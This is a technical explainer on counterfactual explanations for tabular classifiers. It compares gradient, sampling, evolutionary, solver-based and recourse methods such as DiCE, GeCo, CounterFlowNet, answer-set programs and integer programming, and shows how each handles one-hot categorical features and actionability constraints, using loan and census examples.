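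| (1, 0, 0) | −1 | deny | A | deny |
| (0.6, 0, 0.4) | 0.2 | approve | A | deny |
| (0.2, 0.45, 0.35) | 0.5 | approve | B | deny |
| (0.4, 0, 0.6) | 0.8 | approve | C | approve |

The classifier approves a mixture of A and C once the share of C exceeds one third, but the mixture rounds to C only when that share exceeds one half. A search that also minimizes distance tends to stop soon after the share passes one third, where the mixture still rounds to A and loses the approval. Submitting the rounded record to the classifier reveals the problem.

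Projecting after every step can be worse. If a step adds 0.2 × (0, 1, 3) to the vector (1, 0, 0), the result is (1, 0.2, 0.6), which rounds back to A. The next step starts from (1, 0, 0) again, so the search never leaves A.

The search can also penalize incoherent vectors. DiCE, the method from *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, treats each one-hot column as a number between 0 and 1. It adds a penalty if a feature's columns do not sum to 1, and picks the column with the largest value at the end. The vector (0.6, 0, 0.4) incurs no penalty because it sums to 1. Penalizing fractional values would discourage such vectors, but it would also discourage the first small step away from the original category, A.

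DiCE has a safeguard against stopping too early. Its penalty for missing the target is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the classifier's raw score for the desired label. The penalty reaches zero only once s reaches 1, when the predicted probability of approval is about 73%. In the example, (0.6, 0, 0.4) still incurs a penalty of 0.8, which favors increasing the share of C until it reaches two thirds, which rounds to C. This margin makes failures less likely, but they can still occur because the distance term favors points closer to the original input.

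DiCE searches for several counterfactuals at once and rewards them for being different from each other. For two counterfactuals at distance d, the reward is proportional to 1 − 1/(1 + d)². This expression is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3, so most of the reward comes from the first unit of distance. The search starts from random records and runs for up to 5,000 steps. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) still uses DiCE's definition of diverse counterfactuals.

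### Sampling from a softmax

Instead of rounding a mixture, a method can treat it as a set of probabilities and draw one category. Vo and colleagues do this in their method, L2C. A neural network gives every category of feature i a number g, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(gⱼ) / Σₖ exp(gₖ)

The probabilities are positive and sum to 1. L2C draws one category for each feature it changes, so the finished record is always coherent. But a mixture can have a good average score even when most draws from it fail. With probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for C, the average score is 0.2, but 60% of draws on average select A, which results in a denial.

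A random draw has no gradient, so L2C trains its network on mixtures that resemble draws. It adds random noise to the logarithms of the probabilities, divides by a number called the temperature, and applies the softmax again. Without the noise, a temperature of 1 keeps the mixture at (0.6, 0, 0.4), while a temperature of 0.1 sharpens it to about (0.98, 0, 0.02), which scores −0.95. At low temperatures, the classifier thus receives an input close to a real category. With the noise, C still has the largest share 40% of the time.

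L2C makes changes in a forbidden direction unlikely but not impossible by multiplying their probability by e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. On census data, its counterfactuals satisfied these limits on direction 97.6% of the time, though the use of interval midpoints may also have caused some of the violations.

Training L2C involves sending gradients through the classifier, but L2C is fast once trained. When Vo and colleagues requested 100 counterfactuals for each test record in a German credit data set, L2C took 18 seconds in total, excluding training. DiCE took 1,150 seconds with random search and 17,615 seconds with genetic search. L2C does not require a check of the classifier's label after sampling, though a user can filter the results.

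### Random and greedy search

Random search needs only the classifier's outputs. One well-known version, growing spheres, samples records around the original. As Guidotti and Ruggieri describe it in *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers* (2023), the algorithm starts with a large sphere, shrinks it until it reaches the boundary between labels, and returns the closest valid record from a ring around that boundary.

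This works well for numeric features, but moving in a random direction in the encoded columns produces fractions of categories. The simplest remedy is to sample original values, such as "nurse" or "pilot", and encode them afterward.

Greedy search makes one change at a time. NICE, for example, finds the nearest training record with the desired label and copies its values into the original record one after another. If it copies all the columns of a one-hot group together, every intermediate record has exactly one category per feature. At worst, it copies every value and returns the training record itself.

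Greedy methods without such a destination can get stuck. If F₂ cannot change, for example, classifier B in the earlier table flips the label only when F₁ and F₃ both change. A search that keeps a change only if it alters the label will reject each change on its own.

Many searches first find any counterfactual and then improve it. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes CFNOW, a tool for tables, images and text that works this way. Guidotti and Ruggieri's brute-force method also has two stages. It divides each feature into equal-width bins, replaces the values of up to a set number of features with bin centers, and ranks the resulting records by distance. When a record flips the label, the method repeatedly halves the change while keeping the new label.

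Suppose an applicant earns £30,000, the bank approves incomes of £40,000 or more, and the nearest successful bin center is £60,000. The method tests £45,000 (approved), £37,500 (denied), £41,250 (approved), £39,375 (denied) and £40,312.50 (approved). These five queries reduce the excess over the bank's threshold from £20,000 to about £300. Halving cannot recover a bin whose center the classifier rejects, and it does not work for categorical features such as occupation, where values like nurse and pilot have no midpoint.

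### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate records. It makes new candidates by mutation, which changes some values at random, and often by crossover, which combines two candidates. It then keeps the best ones and repeats. Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, give the example of a loan applicant with two mutated copies. Changing age and home ownership gives an approval probability of 0.2, while raising the salary from £35,000 to £42,000 gives 0.7. The algorithm needs the classifier's outputs but not its gradients. It also mutates the original features rather than the columns that encode them, so no candidate can have two categories of the same feature.

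How the algorithm weighs several aims determines which candidates count as best. Under Pareto dominance, a candidate survives unless another is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The unchanged record is useless as a counterfactual, but it always survives this test because no other record has a distance of zero.

Doyle-Finch and Freitas instead rank the aims and put validity first. Lower-ranked aims matter only if two candidates are nearly tied on the higher ones, for example within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared their method with MOC, an earlier algorithm based on Pareto dominance, on three types of classifier and five data sets. Their method did clearly better on validity and about equally well on the other three aims.

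GeCo combined an evolutionary search with a language for constraints, called PLAF. The system takes possible values from a database of past records, and its user can add rules such as these:

- The new gender must equal the old one.
- The new age must be at least the old age.
- If the new level of education is higher, the new age must exceed the old one by more than 4.

(Schleich and Zhang describe the last rule as adding four years, but when ages are in whole years, it requires adding at least five.) The rules must not be circular. For example, if age depends on education, education cannot also depend on age.

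GeCo's GROUP command keeps one-hot columns together. If a user groups the columns for red, green and blue, GeCo replaces all three at once and considers only combinations that occur in the database. The command can also link a zip code to its city, or education to income. For education and income, it can wrongly exclude rare combinations, as rules mined from data can.

GeCo starts its search with only the original record and favors candidates with few changes. It stops when the best k candidates all have the desired label and the latest round has added nothing to them. Because GeCo changes whole groups of features together from the start, these candidates are already coherent and need no later repair.

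GeCo may examine thousands of candidates, so it saves time by storing only each candidate's changed features. If the classifier's code is available, GeCo also simplifies the classifier for each set of changed features. When only age varies, for example, a decision tree may reduce to "age over 30". The two techniques made the search up to five times faster. In Schleich and Zhang's 2021 benchmark, GeCo gave the best explanations at interactive speed.

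### Masks and bin centers in CounterFlowNet

*CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to build a counterfactual in steps. At each step, the network either stops or samples a feature and then a new value for it. A mask removes forbidden changes before the network samples. Training aims to make each finished record's probability proportional to a reward for being valid, close to the original, plausible and limited to few changes. Repeated sampling then gives several good counterfactuals.

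The mask sets the score of each forbidden option to minus infinity, so the softmax gives it a probability of exactly zero. It blocks changes to fixed features, changes in a forbidden direction, and any second change to the same feature. One-hot groups stay valid because each choice selects one value for a whole feature.

Users can add masks after training. On census data, Furman and colleagues tested three increasingly strict sets of constraints. With masks added afterward, 99%, 99% and 97% of the counterfactuals were valid, compared with 99%, 98% and 99% after retraining. All the counterfactuals satisfied the constraints.

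A mask enforces only the rules it contains. In one published example, a man's relationship changes from "other relative" to "wife" while his sex remains male. Each feature has exactly one category, but the two categories contradict each other.

For classifiers that read raw numbers, CounterFlowNet divides each numerical feature into 64 equal-width bins and uses the bin centers. The same example lists an original capital gain of 781 and a capital loss of 34. These figures match the centers of the lowest bins, since gains in the census data run from 0 to 99,999 and losses from 0 to 4,356. The real person may well have had neither.

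After converting bins to numbers, CounterFlowNet runs the classifier again and keeps only the records that get the desired label. The published validity rates are 99.5% to 100% on four data sets with four bins per feature, and 94% to 100% on five data sets where the classifier takes raw numbers as input. The rates below 100% must describe the candidates before this filter, since it would remove every failure.

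Some failures are expected because the reward gives partial credit for near misses. With a typical setting, a candidate with a 45% chance of approval and a 55% chance of denial scores 0.8 out of 1 for validity. The partial credit helps the network learn which direction to take, but it makes the final check necessary.

### Whole categories and permitted ranges in DASH

*DASH* describes a search for counterfactuals in neural networks that repairs each candidate before the classifier labels it. It uses the network's weights to calculate how strongly each numerical feature can affect the output. If the output has to fall by 0.6 and a feature can change it by at most 2 per unit, that feature would have to change by at least 0.3 to be enough on its own. The search therefore tries changes of 0.3 and multiples of it up to 32 times as large, in both directions, as well as the ends of the feature's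 permitted range.

For a categorical feature, it replaces the whole one-hot group with each permitted category in turn. In the example with A, B and C, it would test B and C and find that C works, without considering a mixture of categories. It then uses gradients to find changes to several features at once.

The method clips numbers to their permitted range, so if a risk score may only rise, a proposal to lower it from 65 to 60 becomes 65. It also discards categories that the constraints forbid. The classifier labels only the candidates that remain, and the search carries up to 16 promising candidates that failed into each new round, for at most ten rounds. Finally, the method shrinks the numerical changes by repeated halving while holding the categories fixed, and accepts the result only if it passes the label and constraint checks again.

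The experiments covered four data sets, networks with 2 to 32 layers, and three distances, for a total of 9,000 searches per method. The *DASH* search returned a valid counterfactual within 5% of the closest one found by any of the approximate methods in 94.6% of cases, and took a median of 0.061 seconds. The runner-up, PGD-bisect, did so in 41.1% of cases and took a median of 0.298 seconds. PGD-bisect found a valid counterfactual in 93.6% of cases, but it was often too far from the input to meet the 5% threshold.

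On the FICO credit data, however, rival methods more often came within 5% than DASH did in most settings. That experiment treated all 23 features as numbers, so there were no one-hot groups to keep together. DASH did better on the census data, which had eight such groups. Two methods designed to fool neural networks, FAB and DeepFool, mostly returned records that flipped the label but broke a constraint. The researchers had not given either method the constraints on which changes were allowed.

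### Projections in a fixed order

Repairs can also interfere with each other. Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *When Bits Break Recourse*, study whether a recommended change still works after quantization, which compresses a classifier by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Their search takes a gradient step and then applies four projections in order:

1. It resets features that cannot change.
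2. It clips values to their bounds.
3. It sets the largest column in each one-hot group to 1 and the others to 0.
4. It keeps the k largest changes and undoes the rest.

The last projection can undo the third. Yahyati and colleagues use k = 5 for the census data, and the published procedure counts changed columns rather than changed features. Changing three categories alters six columns, one more than k allows, so the procedure has to reverse one column change, which leaves one feature with either two categories or none. Counting features instead would prevent this.

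Neither the projection procedure nor the training algorithm checks the label after the last projection. This also affects one of the study's main measures, the share of altered records that the original and compressed classifiers label differently. If a projection undoes the flip and both classifiers deny the application, the measure counts no failure.

The final check should still use the classifier that makes the actual decisions. On the census data, compression with 4-bit numbers lowered accuracy only from 85.8% to 85.6%, but the compressed and original classifiers disagreed on 16.3% of the altered records. Using different numbers of bits in different layers reduced the disagreement to 12.1%, and training the compressed classifier to preserve the desired label on altered records reduced it to 6.1%.

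Yahyati and colleagues also prove that if compression changes each label's score by at most ε, a counterfactual survives compression whenever the desired label leads by more than 2ε. When the layers used different numbers of bits, 71% of the altered census records had such a lead, and none of them failed, compared with 42% of the rest. A search for the smallest change tends to stop just past the decision boundary, where the lead is small.

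## Exact search with solvers and logic programs

Exact methods can rule out a closer counterfactual, which a method that tests only some records cannot do. Many exact methods use a solver to search, a general-purpose program that takes a list of conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or establishes that there are none. Constraints on the counterfactual are added to this list, so the result doesn't have to be corrected afterward to meet them.

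### Bertossi's counterfactual intervention program

Bertossi writes the search as an answer-set program, a set of if-then rules from which a solver derives facts. When a rule offers alternatives, the solver follows each one. Each outcome is a stable model, a set of facts that satisfies all the rules and contains only facts the rules support.

In the tennis example, the original record is (sunny, normal, weak), and its label "yes" counts as 1, the label to be explained. The program has six parts:

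- P1 contains the facts, which are the possible values of each feature and the original record.
- P2 makes the original record and every changed record a transition record, from which the search can continue.
- P3 applies to any transition record with the label 1. It replaces the value of one feature with another value from that feature's domain.
- P4 marks a changed record as final if its label is 0.
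- P5 forbids returning to the original record.
- P6 compares the original record with the final one and lists the original values that changed.

P3 does the searching. With x for outlook, y for humidity and z for wind, its core is

E(x′, y, z) or E(x, y′, z) or E(x, y, z′) ← E(x, y, z), label(x, y, z) = 1, x′ ≠ x, y′ ≠ y, z′ ≠ z

The arrow means "if". The right side picks a new value for every feature, and the left side uses one of them.

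In one stable model, humidity rises to high, which changes the label to "no" and ends the search. In another, the outlook changes to rain. The label is still "yes" because the wind is weak, so P3 applies again and changes the wind to strong, which changes the label to "no". Bertossi lists only these two results, but the rules also allow larger ones. For example, the solver can change the wind to strong first and then raise humidity to high.

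Weak constraints remove the counterfactuals that change more features than necessary. An ordinary constraint discards any model that breaks it, while a weak constraint adds a penalty, and the solver keeps the models with the lowest total. Bertossi adds one weak constraint per feature, with a penalty of 1 if the final value differs from the original. The counterfactual with high humidity has a total penalty of 1 and the one with rain and strong wind has a total of 2, so only the first remains.

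The program also needs to avoid endless loops. On an overcast day, the label is always "yes", so the wind could switch between weak and strong without the search ever reaching a final record. Such a model has no changes to count, so it has no penalty and would rank above every real counterfactual. One version of Bertossi's program has a constraint that discards models without a final record.

Adding domain knowledge takes one more line. For example, Bertossi excludes rain with strong wind by forbidding any transition record that combines them. Some restrictions need more care, because P3 requires a new value for every feature even though it uses only one of them. If a user fixes a feature by leaving it only one possible value, P3 can never apply. Bertossi also suggests adding directly to P3 the condition that age may only rise. Taken literally, this would block every change, including a change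 of income, for anyone already in the highest age group.

Once the program has all the counterfactuals, a user can query them. A "brave" query tests whether something holds in at least one stable model, such as whether income ever changes. A "skeptical" query tests whether it holds in all of them. In the tennis example, no feature changes in every counterfactual, because one changes only humidity and another changes only outlook and wind.

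The classifier can be written into the program or called from it. Bertossi first writes the tennis tree as rules, then replaces them with a call to a short Python function and gets the same result. The second version needs only black-box access, but it calls the function on every record in the product space, which takes 12 calls for tennis and up to about 5 × 10¹⁹ for the credit data. Bertossi describes the specification as "ideal" and suggests restricting it in practice, for example to the records in a data sample or to changes in a few features.

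*Why this and not that?* (2025) also uses answer-set programming, to compute contrastive explanations for decision trees trained on three real data sets.

### The program on one-hot columns

Suppose each of the risk score's five columns counts as a separate feature. The applicant starts at (0,1,0,0,0), and raising the score to 81, which gives (0,0,0,0,1), would reverse the denial. Bertossi forbids two 1s in any transition record, so by P2 the ban applies after each flip.

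If the program bans all ten pairs of 1s, none of the four zeros can become 1 while the second column is still 1. The only change left is to set that column to 0, which gives (0,0,0,0,0). In the credit model that Bertossi and colleagues rebuilt, this vector has the same risk as the highest interval, so its label is 0. P4 marks it as final, and P3 no longer applies because the label is not 1. The search stops there and never reaches (0,0,0,0,1).

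The program then outputs a counterfactual in which the applicant has no score. If a different classifier denied the all-zero vector, P3 would apply again and could switch on any of the other four columns. Whether the program works therefore depends on how the classifier labels a record that no applicant can have.

Requiring at least one 1 in every transition record also forbids the all-zero vector, so the program can still change other features but never the risk score. In the rebuilt credit model, all 23 features are one-hot encoded, so the program would have no stable model for any denied applicant, even when a counterfactual exists.

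If the exactly-one rule applied only to final records, the search could pass through incoherent vectors, and the result would still depend on the labels of these impossible vectors. P3 stops at the first record with the label 0, and if that record is incoherent, the constraint discards the whole model.

Treating the five columns as one feature with five possible values solves this problem. P3 can then replace [64,71) with [81,∞) in a single step, without any constraint on columns, and the weak constraints count one change instead of two. The program encodes the record only when it calls the classifier. Bertossi notes that a rule without transition records could handle the encoded score alone, but the score is usually part of a larger record.

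Other rules that link features can cause the same problem. The rule about cholesterol totals blocks any change to just one of the values. The rule about jobs and working hours allows single changes, but the hours must fall to zero before "employed" can change.

### Integer programming and satisfiability solving

Integer programming avoids these difficulties because the solver sets all the values together instead of changing them one at a time. An integer program minimizes a weighted sum under linear constraints and requires some of its variables to be whole numbers. Russell used this approach in 2019 for linear classifiers, such as logistic regression, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold.

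Russell's program minimizes the distance between the original record and the counterfactual under three conditions: the weighted sum must be on the desired side of the threshold, each feature must satisfy the exactly-one rule, and each indicator column must be 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues had instead put the target into the objective as a penalty with a weight λ, which Russell's program does not need. Russell points out that a precise result needs a large λ, which makes the minimization unstable.

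The whole-number requirement is essential. The earlier feature has categories A, B and C, which add 0, 1 and 3 to a score of −1, and a positive score means approval. If fractions are allowed, the smallest change from A that leads to approval is a mixture with just over one third of C. A typical solver uses the size of this change as a lower bound, then splits the problem into two cases. Without C, the score is at most 0 and the applicant is denied, while choosing C gives a score of 2 and approval. This proves that no change smaller than switching to C works.

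To get several counterfactuals, Russell adds constraints that forbid the changes already used and solves the program again. If a new constraint leaves no solution, the method drops that constraint. The search stops when a counterfactual repeats. At about the same time, Ustun, Spangher and Liu developed integer programs for linear classifiers in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018). According to Russell, their programs do not cover features that can be either a number or a special code, as in the credit data.

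MACE, the method of *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, extended exact search to other classifiers. It translates the classifier into a logical formula. According to the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), MACE combines this formula with one for the constraints and one that limits the distance. A satisfiability solver that can handle arithmetic then looks for a record that satisfies all three.

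Repeating the question with different limits narrows down the smallest distance. If a counterfactual exists within a distance of 0.5 but not within 0.25, the smallest distance is between the two, and the next limit to try is 0.375. About ten such questions locate a distance between 0 and 1 to within 0.001.

MACE needs the classifier's internals to write the formula. The term "model-agnostic" in its title refers to the range of classifiers it can translate. Russell's program also needs the classifier's weights. Bertossi's program can run without internals, but then it cannot rule out a whole group of records without submitting them to the classifier.

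### Optimal search in tree ensembles

Tree ensembles suit exact search because their outputs change only when a feature crosses a known threshold. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna and colleagues compare four exact methods, including their own, CPCF. CPCF uses constraint programming, in which each variable has a finite list of possible values and the solver repeatedly removes values that can no longer be part of a solution.

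CPCF represents the value of a numerical feature by the number of the interval that contains it. If the trees split the risk score at 64, 71, 76 and 81, the intervals are numbered 0 to 4, and a score of 65 is in interval 1. The penalty for moving to another interval is the distance from the current score to that interval's nearest edge, so it is 71 − 65 = 6 points for interval 2 and 16 for interval 4.

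CPCF applies an ExactlyOne constraint to each categorical feature's one-hot columns and to the leaves of each tree, since a record ends up in exactly one leaf per tree. Other constraints link the leaves to the feature values. For example, if a leaf requires a score of at least 71, choosing it forces the score's interval number to be at least 2. Finally, the desired label must get a higher total score than any other.

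The other three methods are MACE, OCEAN and a method based on maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT. OCEAN is an integer program that Parmentier and Vidal published in 2021. MaxSAT uses only true/false variables and, like Bertossi's program, has hard conditions and weighted soft ones. It represents a number by which thresholds the number has passed, as in thermometer encoding. A rise from 65 to 81 passes three thresholds and breaks soft conditions with weights of 6, 5 and 5, which add up to the distance of 16. (The method then scales these weights to the feature's range.)

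Khouna and colleagues tested the methods on ten data sets, mostly with ensembles of 100 trees, and allowed 900 seconds per counterfactual. They did not limit which features could change. The best method depended on how the trees vote:

| Ensemble | How the trees combine | Fastest method |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, hard voting | each tree casts one vote | MaxSAT |
| Random forest, soft voting | each tree gives every label a score | CPCF |
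| XGBoost | the trees' scores add up | CPCF |

MaxSAT slows down in the second and third cases because adding up decimal scores is harder to express with true/false variables than counting votes. For soft voting, CPCF's median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across the data sets, and OCEAN's from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds. Without the time spent setting up the problem, the two are about equally fast. MACE was the fastest method in only one of 3,380 comparisons and does not support XGBoost.

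If stopped early, CPCF and OCEAN can also return the best counterfactual found so far and a lower bound on the minimum objective value, which shows how much better the optimum could be.

### Precomputed maps

These solvers start again for every applicant. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, do most of the computation in advance. A tree ensemble divides the product space into boxes, within which the label is constant, so the nearest counterfactual is the closest point in the nearest box with the desired label. Their method, CF-Maps, extracts the boxes once and stores them in a search tree that groups nearby boxes together. The search skips a group only if every box in it is farther away than the best box found so far, so the result remains exact.

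On one medical data set, with forests of 100 trees, preparing the map took 467 seconds. The map then produced 1,000 optimal counterfactuals in 32 seconds, while OCEAN took almost twelve hours. But on the breast cancer data, preparation took 557 seconds and OCEAN needed only about 1.1 seconds per counterfactual, so the map saves time only after about 500 requests. A bank would also need a new map whenever it retrained its classifier.

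The number of boxes can grow very quickly with the size of the forest. For 1,000 deeper trees on the breast cancer data, preparation took 6,633 seconds. A second version stops after a million boxes and leaves the rest of the space unexplored. The nearest box with the desired label must be optimal if it is at least as close as any unexplored part. This version took 180 seconds to prepare, and every counterfactual it returned in the experiments met this condition.

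In the same experiments, counterfactuals from DiCE, an approximate method, were on average between 1.0 and 4.8 times as far away as necessary, depending on the data set. On a credit-risk data set, the average was only 1.3 times, but DiCE found no counterfactual for 16.6% of the records. Feature Tweaking, another approximate method, adjusts a record to fit a different leaf of a single tree. It failed on 41% to 93% of records.

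### Counterfactuals that hold over a region

A closest counterfactual is a single record, and the label may change back if anything else about the person changes. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses solvers to determine which original values must stay the same to keep the new label.

In one example, a classifier with three binary features returns 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1. The record (1,0,0) has the label 0, and changing either x₂ or x₃ to 1 flips it. The two changes are the same size, but changing x₃ guarantees the new label whatever the other two values are, while changing x₂ guarantees it only as long as x₁ stays 1.

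The method first finds an altered record with the other label, changing no more features than necessary. It then finds a sufficient reason for that record's new label. The new values in this reason are the changes to make, and the original values are the ones the person has to keep. For the altered record (1,1,0), the reason is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, so x₂ must change to 1 and x₁ must stay at 1.

Ignatiev and colleagues computed such explanations for XGBoost ensembles with MaxSAT and for neural networks with integer programming. The explanations generally required no more changes than those from popular methods that return a single record. The extra information would help a loan applicant, since other parts of a credit file are likely to change while the applicant works on one.

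### PACE and the effect of the rules

*PACE* (Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues, 2026) combines answer-set programming with a black-box neural network that predicts whether a person in the Adult census data earns more than $50,000. Of the five features it uses, age and sex are fixed, education can move by one level, occupation can change only to those on a list of permitted moves, and weekly hours can change by 5 or 10.

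The answer-set program works with the original values instead of one-hot columns. It generates the permitted records with one change, and the network labels them. If none has the other label, the program allows more changes.

The table shows the results for 1,000 people. "Met the rules" is the share of counterfactuals that satisfy the rules. Iakovets and colleagues call this share "plausibility".

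| Method | Flipped the label | Met the rules | Average features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 24.0% | 100% | 1.242 |
| Wachter-style | 13.1% | 0.8% | 1.023 |
| VCNet-style | 32.5% | 45.2% | 1.365 |
| C-CHVAE-style | 53.1% | 17.1% | 1.527 |
| DiCE | 74.2% | 4.2% | 1.953 |
| Random search | 77.8% | 2.7% | 1.671 |

DiCE flipped the label for about three times as many people as PACE, but only 4.2% of its counterfactuals met the rules. Multiplying the two rates gives the approximate share of people who got a counterfactual that both flipped the label and met the rules: 24% for PACE, 15% for the VCNet-style method and 3% for DiCE. PACE found nothing for the other 76%. Its average number of changes is low partly because the average leaves out everyone for whom a small change was not enough.

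The comparison favors PACE in two ways. Only PACE was given the rules in this run, so its 100% was guaranteed by design, while the other methods could meet the rules only by chance. Of the competitors from the literature, only DiCE ran on its official code. Iakovets and colleagues wrote simplified versions of VCNet and C-CHVAE, which use neural networks to generate realistic records, and of the method by Wachter and colleagues.

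A second experiment with 200 people separated the effect of the rules from that of the solver. When random search could draw only from permitted records, it flipped the label for 29.5% of people with an average of 1.305 changes, exactly the same as PACE, and was slightly faster. When it could propose any record and discarded those that broke the rules, only 10.8% of its proposals were permitted, and it flipped the label for 22.0% of people.

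Exhaustive search beats random search when there are more permitted records to choose from. Under the original rules, each person had an average of about 57 permitted records, and a random search with 80 attempts did as well as an exhaustive one. Iakovets and colleagues then loosened the rules to allow larger moves in education, occupation and hours. With about 703 permitted records per person, exhaustive search succeeded for 76.7% of people and random search for 66.7%. With about 925, the rates were 82.7% and 76.0%. The original success rate of 24% was therefore low mainly because the rules were strict.

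Iakovets and colleagues also found that PACE's counterfactuals were at an average distance of 0.354 from their five nearest training records, compared with 0.944 for unconstrained search. Some of this difference is expected, since the rules allow only small changes to a real person's record.

A counterfactual can meet all the rules and still be unrealistic if the rules are flawed. The published program lets education decrease, so a permitted counterfactual can replace a bachelor's degree with an associate degree. The program also keeps age fixed when a person gains a degree that would take years to earn.

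## Actionability and the changes open to a person

An exact search can prove that no closer counterfactual exists, but the applicant also needs a way to change their current record into the new one. Our applicant cannot directly raise their risk score from 65 to 81, though changes to other features might still get them the loan.

### Actions and reachable records

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu define recourse as a person's ability to obtain the desired outcome from a given classifier by changing features that they can act on. They look for the solution to

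minimize cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = "approve" and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the person's record and f is the classifier. An action a lists one change per feature, with zeros for the features that stay the same. The action set A(x) contains every action open to a person with the record x. Adding each of these actions to x gives the reachable set,

R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}

which includes x itself, because doing nothing counts as an action. If no action in A(x) leads to approval, the person has no recourse, and their denial is a fixed prediction.

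A few kinds of formula from Kothari and colleagues cover most limits on what people can change:

| Limit | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature | aⱼ = 0 | number of dependents |
| One-way change | aⱼ ≥ 0 | having a PhD, which can go from 0 to 1 |
| Whole numbers | xⱼ + aⱼ ∈ {0, 1, …, 10} | number of accounts |
| Encoding | the values xⱼ + aⱼ are 0 or 1 and sum to 1 | "married" and "single" |
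| Implication | x_hours + a_hours ≤ 168 · (x_employed + a_employed) | no working hours without a job |
| Linked change | a_history ≤ a_age | years of account history and age |

The first three limits apply to one feature at a time, and the last three link several features. (Kothari and colleagues print the implication with the two features swapped, which would let someone without a job work 40 hours a week.)

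The same altered record can be reachable for one person and not for another. Suppose a bank would approve someone aged 40 with 8 years of account history and 2 credit cards. The first applicant is 38, with 6 years of history and 5 cards. The action (+2, +2, −3) satisfies every limit, so they can reach the approved record by waiting two years and giving up three cards. The second applicant is 39, with 6 years of history and 2 cards, and so starts closer to the approved record. But they cannot reach it, because the action they need, (+1, +2, 0), adds two years of history in one year.

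Whether recourse exists also depends on the bounds for open-ended features such as income. If income can rise without limit, a linear classifier that gives it any positive weight will approve anyone whose income rises enough. Ustun, Spangher and Liu recommend loose bounds, so that auditors do not conclude that a person has no recourse only because a bound was too tight. The cost function then has to distinguish drastic actions from modest ones. For audits, they propose measuring cost as the largest change in any feature's percentile rank, so moving only income from the 50th to the 70th percentile has a cost of 0.20.

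They used this cost to audit classifiers trained on the records of 30,000 credit card customers. A stronger penalty on the classifier's weights, which leaves fewer features in use, hardly affected accuracy. But it nearly doubled the median cost of recourse, from 0.20 to 0.39, and left some people with no recourse. They traced the lack of recourse to a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. If the feature recorded only recent defaults, people could recover from an old one.

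Training data also affect the cost of recourse. When Ustun, Spangher and Liu left people under 35 out of the training data for another credit classifier, the median cost for young adults was 0.66, compared with 0.14 when the data included them.

### Encoding rules as actionability or domain knowledge

Kothari and colleagues count the one-hot rule, a coherence constraint, among the "inherent" actionability constraints, which apply to everyone. This group also includes physical limits and bans on changing protected attributes. Bertossi instead treats the one-hot rule as domain knowledge, along with the ban on combining rain with strong wind and the rule that age cannot decrease. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals and Explanations* (Bertossi, 2021) also discusses actionable counterfactuals under the heading of domain knowledge.

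Kothari and colleagues' choice makes it easier to prove that a person has no recourse. All the limits go into one action set, so a single search can determine whether recourse exists. Personal circumstances can only remove actions from that set, so someone without recourse under the inherent constraints has none in practice. If people disagree about the constraints, an auditor can use only those that everyone accepts. If the person can't reverse a denial under those constraints, they can't reverse it under any of the proposed sets of constraints.

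Bertossi writes each rule as a separate line of a logic program, which makes the rules easier to change. Bertossi points out that a procedural method would probably need changes to its code. The program can also label a finished counterfactual "actionable" if it meets extra conditions. A counterfactual that gives Alice's birthplace as Luxembourg could then stay in the results without that label.

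Neither classification distinguishes an incoherent record, which is impossible for everyone, from a record that is only out of reach for one applicant. Testing for the two separately shows whether a record failed because it is incoherent or because this applicant cannot make the change, which a single combined test cannot show.

### Checking every reachable record

The method of Kothari and colleagues lists the whole reachable set before it uses the classifier. A solver finds the smallest action in A(x) other than doing nothing, and the method adds the resulting record to the list. It then excludes that action and runs the solver again, repeating until no actions remain. Finally, it runs the classifier on every listed record.

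If the classifier approves at least one reachable record, the person has recourse. If it denies every record on the list, the method certifies that the person has no recourse when the list is complete, and abstains when it is incomplete.

Reachable sets grow quickly with the number of features, so the method divides the features into groups with no constraints between them. If three groups have 4, 5 and 6 reachable combinations, the solver needs to find only 15 combinations to describe 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 records. These combinations do not depend on the classifier, so a bank can reuse them to compare several classifiers.

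Sometimes we can show that an applicant has recourse without querying the classifier. Suppose a data set contains 100 people who repaid their loans, and 20 of them have feature values that the applicant could change theirs to match. If the classifier wrongly denies fewer than 20 of the 100, it must approve at least one of those 20, so the applicant has recourse.

In a small example, Kothari and colleagues show how an accurate classifier can leave people without recourse. The classifier predicts whether each of 150 people will repay a loan, using two binary features: whether they have applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both features can change only from 0 to 1.

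| Applied before, at least 60 | Did not repay | Repaid | Most accurate decision | Errors | Reachable records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 10 | 25 | approve | 10 | all four |
| (0,1) | 11 | 25 | approve | 11 | (0,1), (1,1) |
| (1,0) | 12 | 25 | approve | 12 | (1,0), (1,1) |
| (1,1) | 27 | 15 | deny | 15 | (1,1) |

The most accurate classifier follows the majority in each row and makes 48 errors. It denies the 27 + 15 = 42 people in the last row, who cannot become younger or undo an earlier application. All 42 have fixed predictions, including the 15 who repaid. Any classifier that approves the last row makes at least 10 + 11 + 12 + 27 = 60 errors, so giving these people access to credit costs 12 more errors. (The action set printed with the example lets the age feature fall instead of rise, but the printed reachable sets match the table.)

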